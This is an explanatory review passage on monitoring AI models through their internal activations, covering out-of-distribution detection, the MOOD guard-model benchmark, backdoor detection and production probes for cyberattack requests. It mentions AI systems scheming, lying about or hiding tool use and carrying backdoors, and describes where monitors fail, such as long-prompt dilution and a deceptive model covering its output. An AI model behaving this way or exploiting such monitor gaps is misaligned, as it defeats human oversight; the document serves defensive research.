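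Saghir didn't identify why hateful tweets are packed tightly. It may be because they are more alike than ordinary tweets, which can be about anything.

The ranking reversed on only some datasets. On held-out texts, the distance scored 0.742 for spam and 0.657 for jailbreaks, though the jailbreak test had only 18 texts per group and its score is compatible with chance. Of ten further datasets, five scored clearly above chance, including prompt injections (0.711) and encyclopedia topics (0.792), and the other five were inconclusive. The ranking did reverse in two tests whose rules Saghir fixed in advance, with scores of 0.467 on the toxic online comments and 0.435 on ironic tweets. A nearest-neighbour distance scored even lower on the ironic tweets, at 0.415.

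Flipping the score for hateful tweets would raise the result from 0.444 to 0.556, which is still too close to chance to be useful for finding them. The same flip would lower the result on spam from 0.742 to 0.258. A developer would need labelled examples to know when to flip, and could use them to train a classifier instead, which did better on the hateful tweets. The reversals are mild and the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

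### Can one score work for every kind of unfamiliar input?

Sometimes the features don't contain the information needed to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features largely overlapped.

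Li and colleagues argue that using classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs has a basic fault, because the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature distance measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and softmax probability measures how sure the model is of a label. For example, ordinary photos that contain several objects make a classifier unsure, and uncertainty scores separated them from photos of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, as it was about familiar photos.

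To estimate how well any feature-based method could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images. With features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier still couldn't fully separate ordinary photos from a difficult set of unknown classes, and its AUROC stayed below 0.95. They treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based method. That is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but the result does show that using a bigger network doesn't eliminate the problem.

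The Mahalanobis distance fell well short of this limit, partly because it uses every direction in the features, including irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the useful directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images, and choosing them for one set made detection worse on others.

Modelling the familiar data directly, without a classifier, and flagging improbable inputs can also fail. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector based on the correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar mean at minus infinity reaches about 0.92, because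 it gives larger values higher unfamiliarity scores. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best detector depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x \mid \text{familiar})$, and familiar data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when familiar data can be enough to learn detection, extending a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Detection is learnable in this setting if, given enough familiar examples, a learner's error comes as close as desired to the lowest possible, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. They find a necessary condition for learnability and prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios.

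Roughly, the condition is that a single detector can do as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time. This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If both friends and spammers send the message "Call me now", a detector has to be wrong about one of them. The better choice depends on how often spammers send it, and a detector can't learn that from friends' messages alone.

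Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their own negative results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, add that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition that lets the number of examples needed depend on the case. Uniform learnability requires a single number that is enough for every case.

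For example, suppose familiar inputs are numbers in a few unknown ranges, and unfamiliar ones fall in the gaps between them. A detector can flag any number that is more than some margin from every example it has seen, and shrink the margin as it sees more examples. A finite number of examples is enough for any given gap width, but that number grows without limit as the gaps get narrower. This answers the impossibility results, but an operator who doesn't know how narrow the gaps are still can't tell whether they have enough data.

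The obvious remedies have limits too. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier put bottles and cans in this class but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. They also trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outlier images. It detected most kinds of new class better, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

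Li and colleagues conclude that people should first decide whether they want to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. If scans come from a new hospital's machine, a model that still reads them correctly is more useful than one that flags the new machine. They accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Language models have an advantage here, because training to predict every kind of text favors representing far more than the difference between a cat and a truck.

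### Adding unfamiliarity to a safety filter

An imperfect detector may still catch failures that other safeguards miss. This is hard to test with existing guard models, because their developers have already trained them on most known kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven types of misbehaviour. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

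They computed the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's final-layer activations, using safe training conversations as reference data, and added it to the guard model's own score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{distance}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of the known type of unsafe conversation, so they didn't use the seven new types for tuning. The table shows the share of each type that the monitors caught, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The guard model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The last column adds the text's perplexity.

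| Misbehaviour | Guard model | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

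The distance helped with all seven types. In five of the six models that Feng and colleagues tested, adding the distance alone helped more than adding perplexity alone. The paper's headline averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 44.8% with the distance added, include the known type of unsafe conversation. Over only the seven new types, the averages are 31.3% and 38.1%.

These are useful gains, but the monitors still missed nearly all of the insecure code and the deception about tools, the failures most relevant to agents. The activations may explain why some gains are small. In a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, so their distances weren't unusual. Feng and colleagues think the network had lost distinctions that weren't needed for its training task, much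 as the cat classifier did with dogs.

They also report that in the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7% when combined with both unfamiliarity scores, about the same as the 36.0% reached by a guard model 20 times larger without them. In the Gemma family, the smallest model with both scores reached 34.8%, below the 40.4% reached by the largest model without them.

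Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarm rate on Swahili conversations from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate. An operator can therefore correct false alarms like these quickly once somebody has confirmed that the flagged conversations are harmless. But the 1% false positive rate holds only for familiar conversations, and every new language, customer or file format could cause many more false alarms. Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili, so it isn't clear how many of those the corrected detector would miss.

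### Unusual causes of ordinary outputs

An output can look fine even though the model produced it for the wrong reason. Suppose an attacker tampers with an image classifier's training to plant a backdoor, so that it answers "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the picture. If the checkerboard appears on a photo of an aeroplane, the answer is correct, so checking the answer won't reveal the backdoor. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases by looking for unusual internal causes. It requires a set of trusted examples in which the model worked normally, but nobody has to understand the mechanism.

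Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice". When it contained one of 16 names like "Bob", they trained the models to use a faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The trusted data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising names from the trusted data. An earlier version with only two names had made the task look easier than it was.

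No detector was effective across all models and tasks. Among detectors that could also use unlabelled test data, the best had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.926 and 0.806 when Alice's and Bob's answers were the same, so it was detecting more than a difference in the output. But on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance.

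More elaborate detectors didn't help much. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were hard for one method were usually hard for the others. In a research update, EleutherAI, the non-profit lab where two of them work, also reported trying a normalising flow, which learns to transform activations into a simple known distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them using a small number of active features. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI called the overall results "discouraging" because the detectors couldn't reliably find Llama's quirky behaviour, even though it was clearly quirky.

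Attackers can make things harder by finding inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, respond by not comparing activations at all. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how each one affects its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a new input and a trusted example depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. With $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, the basic score is

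$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the changed parameters, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat y$ is the answer the original model gave. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the answer.

A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, or somebody would notice it. Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore rely mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs, so the two losses respond to different changes and the backdoor should give a low score.

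Their method had an AUROC above 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. This is much better than the results on quirky models, but the tasks are different, and a planted backdoor may be easier to isolate than bad behavior that a model learns in ordinary training. The method also takes more computation than calculating a distance, since every input has to go through many altered copies of the model.

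## How does a probe read information from activations?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can ignore textual differences unrelated to the label. An unfamiliarity score can't do this, which is why Saghir's linear classifier did better on hateful tweets than the distance score.

### From labelled texts to a score

Suppose an engineer wants a probe that detects spam. The work has five steps:

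1. Collect spam and ordinary emails, and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run the language model on each email and save the activation at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the saved activations from part of the collection.
4. Choose a threshold using emails that played no part in the fit.
5. Measure the error rates on emails that played no part in either choice.

The regression adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $h$ and turns the result into a probability:

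$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w^\top h + b$$

With weights (2, −1), a bias of −0.5 and the activation (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is 0.73.

Fitting adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for an email with label 1 is $-\ln p$. If the activation above came from a spam email, its loss is 0.31. The adjustment adds a multiple of $(1-p)h$ to the weights and the same multiple of $(1-p)$ to the bias. If the multiple is 1, the weights become (2.27, −0.87) and the bias −0.23, which raises the probability for this email to 0.83. Ordinary emails change the weights in the opposite direction, and fitting ends when no further change lowers the average loss.

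Testing on new emails matters because a probe has so many weights. An activation in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can almost always separate 1,000 training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Engineers usually penalize large weights to limit this overfitting.

The test texts also have to be new to the probe. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI trained probes on GPT-4o to predict whether its answers to factual questions were correct. They had several answers to many of the questions, so they put all the answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe could have done well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

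The probe's output probability also depends on how common spam was in the training data. If half the training emails were spam but only one in a thousand emails is spam in actual use, the actual probability of spam is about 0.3% when the output is 0.73. It's safer to treat the output as a score and set the threshold from measured false positive rates.

Nobody knows in advance which layer to use. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), probes often do best in the middle layers, but the best layer varies with the model and the property being probed. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o's layers. The choice of token also matters, and a monitor for long texts has to combine scores from many tokens.

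### Other ways to choose the weights

The simplest alternative to logistic regression is to average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average of the negative ones. This difference of means requires no fitting, but it ignores how much each number in the activation varies.

Suppose the positive examples have mean (1, 1) and the negative ones (−1, −1). In both groups, the two numbers are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The difference of means is (2, 2), which weights both numbers equally and gives an AUROC of 0.92. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance also uses, changes the weights to (0.5, 8) and raises the AUROC to 0.998, because the second number is much less noisy. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. Given enough data, logistic regression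 finds the same direction here without estimating the covariance.

The covariance and the regression weights are hard to estimate from little data, so the difference of means can be the safer choice. Data will often be scarce for the behaviours that matter most, because a model that rarely misbehaves produces few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this scarcity with spam. When they had 1 to 10 spam emails, training with 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary emails made no difference to AUROC.

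They also asked a language model to write more spam. Doubling the examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so probes may work less well on subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

Some patterns are out of reach for any weighted sum. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. The positive examples are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), the negative ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates them. A small neural network can do it:

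$$s = g(h_1 - h_2) + g(h_2 - h_1)$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 1 for both positive examples and 0 for both negative ones. A nonlinear probe like this can read more than a linear one, but it can also do more of the work itself, which makes its success harder to interpret.

### Thermometers for neural networks

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, traces the idea to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties from word vectors.

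Alain and Bengio trained probes on the activations of image classifiers to predict the same labels the classifiers were trained to predict. For ResNet-50, which sorts photos into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 88% after three of the network's 16 blocks, 51% after 13 and 31% after the last. It fell at nearly every block, which surprised them because the training objective only requires the categories to be easy to separate at the final layer.

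Later layers can improve the form of the information about the photo, but they can't add to it, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photo of a lion and the same file printed as rows of letters and digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photo would let a person recognize the lion quickly enough to escape.

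"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" also describes using probes to find a fault in a network. The network had 128 layers, far too many for its task of recognising digits, and a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the fault, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the layers that the shortcut skipped.

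A successful probe doesn't show that a network has learned the property the probe detects, because even random calculations can make images easier to classify. In one small digit classifier, a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the early layers before the network had been trained.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

In a review, Belinkov complains that researchers used words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" for what probes measure without defining them. The review's arguments distinguish three claims about information in a model's activations. The information is present if some decoder, however complicated, could recover it. It is accessible if a simple decoder can. It is used if the model's output depends on it.

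To say that information is present in activations is a very weak claim. The sentence "The dog barked" contains everything needed to work out that "dog" is a noun, so any activations that preserve the sentence also contain that information. A powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn to label nouns from these activations even if the language model had done nothing to identify them.

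Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they made a control task by randomly assigning each word one of the same 45 labels, so "dog" might get label 17 wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

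| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted meaningless labels almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy on real labels. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not consistently help.

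Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

A weakness of this test is that high accuracy on random labels may come from activations that preserve word identity well, and not only from a probe with a large capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks on similar grounds, after its own method looked unselective on this test but selective on another. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. A probe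 that has to memorise many exceptions needs more bits than an equally accurate probe that memorises fewer.

A probe can also be selective for the wrong reason. A spam probe that picked up only the length of an email would be selective, because length doesn't help to predict random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

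Belinkov points out that control tasks suit words better than whole texts. The word "dog" appears in both the training and the test data, but most emails appear only once, so a probe that memorises a random label for one email can't use it on another. Researchers can instead randomise labels over a feature that repeats across texts, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would correct a wrong answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels scored higher by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263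 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a simple, selective probe shows only that information is accessible, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

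To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fitted a linear probe, removed the direction it had found, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. The formula for removing a direction is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

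where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. For the probe with weights (2, −1), this turns the activation (1, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.8). The weighted sum is now 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other activation after the same treatment, so the old probe can no longer tell two texts apart.

Elazar and colleagues did this to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing any directions might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random ones as a comparison. With nothing removed, BERT was right about 94% of the time.

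| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
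| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the removal hurt. Elazar and colleagues claimed this negative result only for this part of the network. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, prediction accuracy fell somewhat, mostly for removals from the middle layers.

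The large drops in the table are less trustworthy. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which left very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties they tested.

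They then tried a gentler method, which removes one difference of means per class, or 41 directions for grammatical relations. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points rather than 87.

Removing too little is just as misleading. A common shortcut is to delete only the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem using an activation that contains the same fact twice, $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first number, deleting it leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but both a new probe and the model can still read the second number perfectly.

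Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as parity, or tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After one direction was deleted, new probes were as accurate as the old ones. The single deletion lowered the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and a task about reordering objects, but repeated deletion lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting random directions lowered it by at most 4%. On its own, the small effect of the single deletion might have suggested that the networks didn't need the information. In one run, the network still solved the parity task after linear probes could no longer read the parity, possibly because it also stored the answer in a nonlinear form.

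The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best layer for intervening. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang retrained to count nested brackets, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Larger models and models with different architectures showed a similar gap.

### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for structure in activations without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

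$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. Tillman and Mossing's SAE for GPT-4o had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active at each token. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept, which they can identify by reading the texts that activate it.

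Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They used 113 yes/no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They also used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods for each task, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The SAE probes didn't help when training data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

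The features did make it easier to see what a probe relied on. One probe detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences and did poorly when the researchers changed the sentences' language. One of its eight features was for mentions of living rooms, and another was for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the altered sentences by 0.024. The same pruning made a probe for politicians worse, so a feature with an odd description may still be useful.

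SAEs may fall short because they don't recover concepts cleanly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests them on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Logistic regression identified when a feature was active with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are correct.) Some information is also spread over many features. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the study's tests for the same property.

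SAEs can also help test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's true/false answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers and removing 54 flipped 27%, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half: 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. So the features that only the probe relied on still had some effect on the model's answers.

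### Asking a question before reading the answer

Tillman and Mossing compared plain and SAE probes with a third method, prompted probing. This method adds a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and reads the activation just before the model answers. They think the question makes the model collect relevant information from the whole passage at the last token, where a probe can easily read it.

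The tests covered harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing was generally the best method when labelled examples were few, and it beat plain probes at the last token. With more examples, SAE probes caught up. Asking GPT-4o the question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline that needed no training data, but with enough examples all the probes could beat it, by an especially large margin on wrong factual answers. Prompted probes also held up better than SAE probes when trained on English texts and tested on other languages.

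These results are more favorable to SAEs than those of Kantamneni and colleagues. This may be partly because the SAE probes used the highest value of each feature across all tokens, while the plain probes used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, the apparent advantage of such SAE probes shrank once plain probes could also use many tokens. However, Tillman and Mossing tried taking the highest value across tokens for plain probes, and it made them worse.

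Prompted probing takes more compute than plain probing because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. Placing the question at the end avoids some of this extra compute, since the model can then process the text once for several questions. A dedicated filter may still need less compute. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

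They also note that a model can tell from the added question that somebody is checking the text, so a deceptive model might cover for its own unsafe output. A plain probe avoids this problem because it reads activations that the model has already computed.

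## How well do probes detect misuse in deployed models?

A company that wants to know whether people are using its chatbot to plan cyberattacks could have a second language model read every conversation. If that model is as large as the chatbot, this roughly doubles the computation. A probe needs far less because the chatbot already computes the activations when it answers, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

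Only whoever runs the chatbot can save compute by reusing its activations. A customer who uses it over the internet can't see them, and would have to run another model to get activations to probe.

### Training on invented conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used GPT-4o to write training examples in a range of tones, lengths and languages. They then removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words like "minor" or "trivial".

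The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. On six existing datasets, five of them natural rather than synthetic text, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used noticeably improved its performance.

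At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone if a false alarm directly affects a user. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

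### Why developers use two stages

Because misuse is rare, a probe can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, as AdaptiveGuard would. If a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a probe that catches 90% of harmful exchanges with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which the probe reads everything and a more expensive classifier reads only what the probe passes on. If the second classifier has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, the numbers look like this:

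| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms from the probe | 90 | 9,999 |
| Alarms that the second classifier confirms | 81 | 100 |

The second classifier runs on 1% of the traffic, and nearly half of the alarms that remain after it are actual misuse. Cascades will do worse in practice, because the harmless exchanges that a probe wrongly flags are often ones that any classifier would flag.

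McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe scored conversations and passed those closest to the median score to a language model. For most of the language models they tried, the cascade performed better than the probe or the language model alone. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell among the uncertain cases. In real traffic the median conversation is clearly harmless, so a cascade has to use fixed score thresholds to choose which conversations to pass on.

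### Finding one request in a million tokens

Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask its Gemini 2.5 Flash model for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is a hard test because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The harmless examples in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) include a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

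The probes also had to work on very long prompts. Training on these takes a lot of computing resources, so most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request before, after or within a large amount of ordinary code.

A probe gives a score $s_j$ at each token $j$, and something has to combine these into one score for the whole prompt. Three common ways are

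$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad \text{attention} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j$$

where $q_j$ is a second learned score for how much token $j$ should count.

Suppose one harmful token scores 6 and the other 99 tokens score −1. The mean is (6 − 99)/100 = −0.93, barely above the score of the other tokens, while the maximum is 6. Attention also works well here. If $q_j$ equals $s_j$, the harmful token gets 92% of the weight and the result is 5.42. But in a prompt of a million tokens, the small weights of the other tokens add up, so the harmful token gets only 0.1% of the weight and the result falls to −0.99.

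Using the maximum token score avoids dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of setting off an alarm.

Kramár and colleagues' compromise is to compute the attention average inside every window of 10 consecutive tokens and take the highest result. In the example this gives about 5.94, however long the prompt is. Their tests show both problems and how far the compromise helps:

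| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum-based probe (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

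The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Training on long prompts worked slightly better than using the windows but raised the training cost 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes, a variant of the windowed one, outperforms all the language models. Their results don't support this, since that probe's weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

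AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, was also used to search for better probes. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based ones without any information about them. The best design performed about as well as the windowed probe.

Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error. This cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

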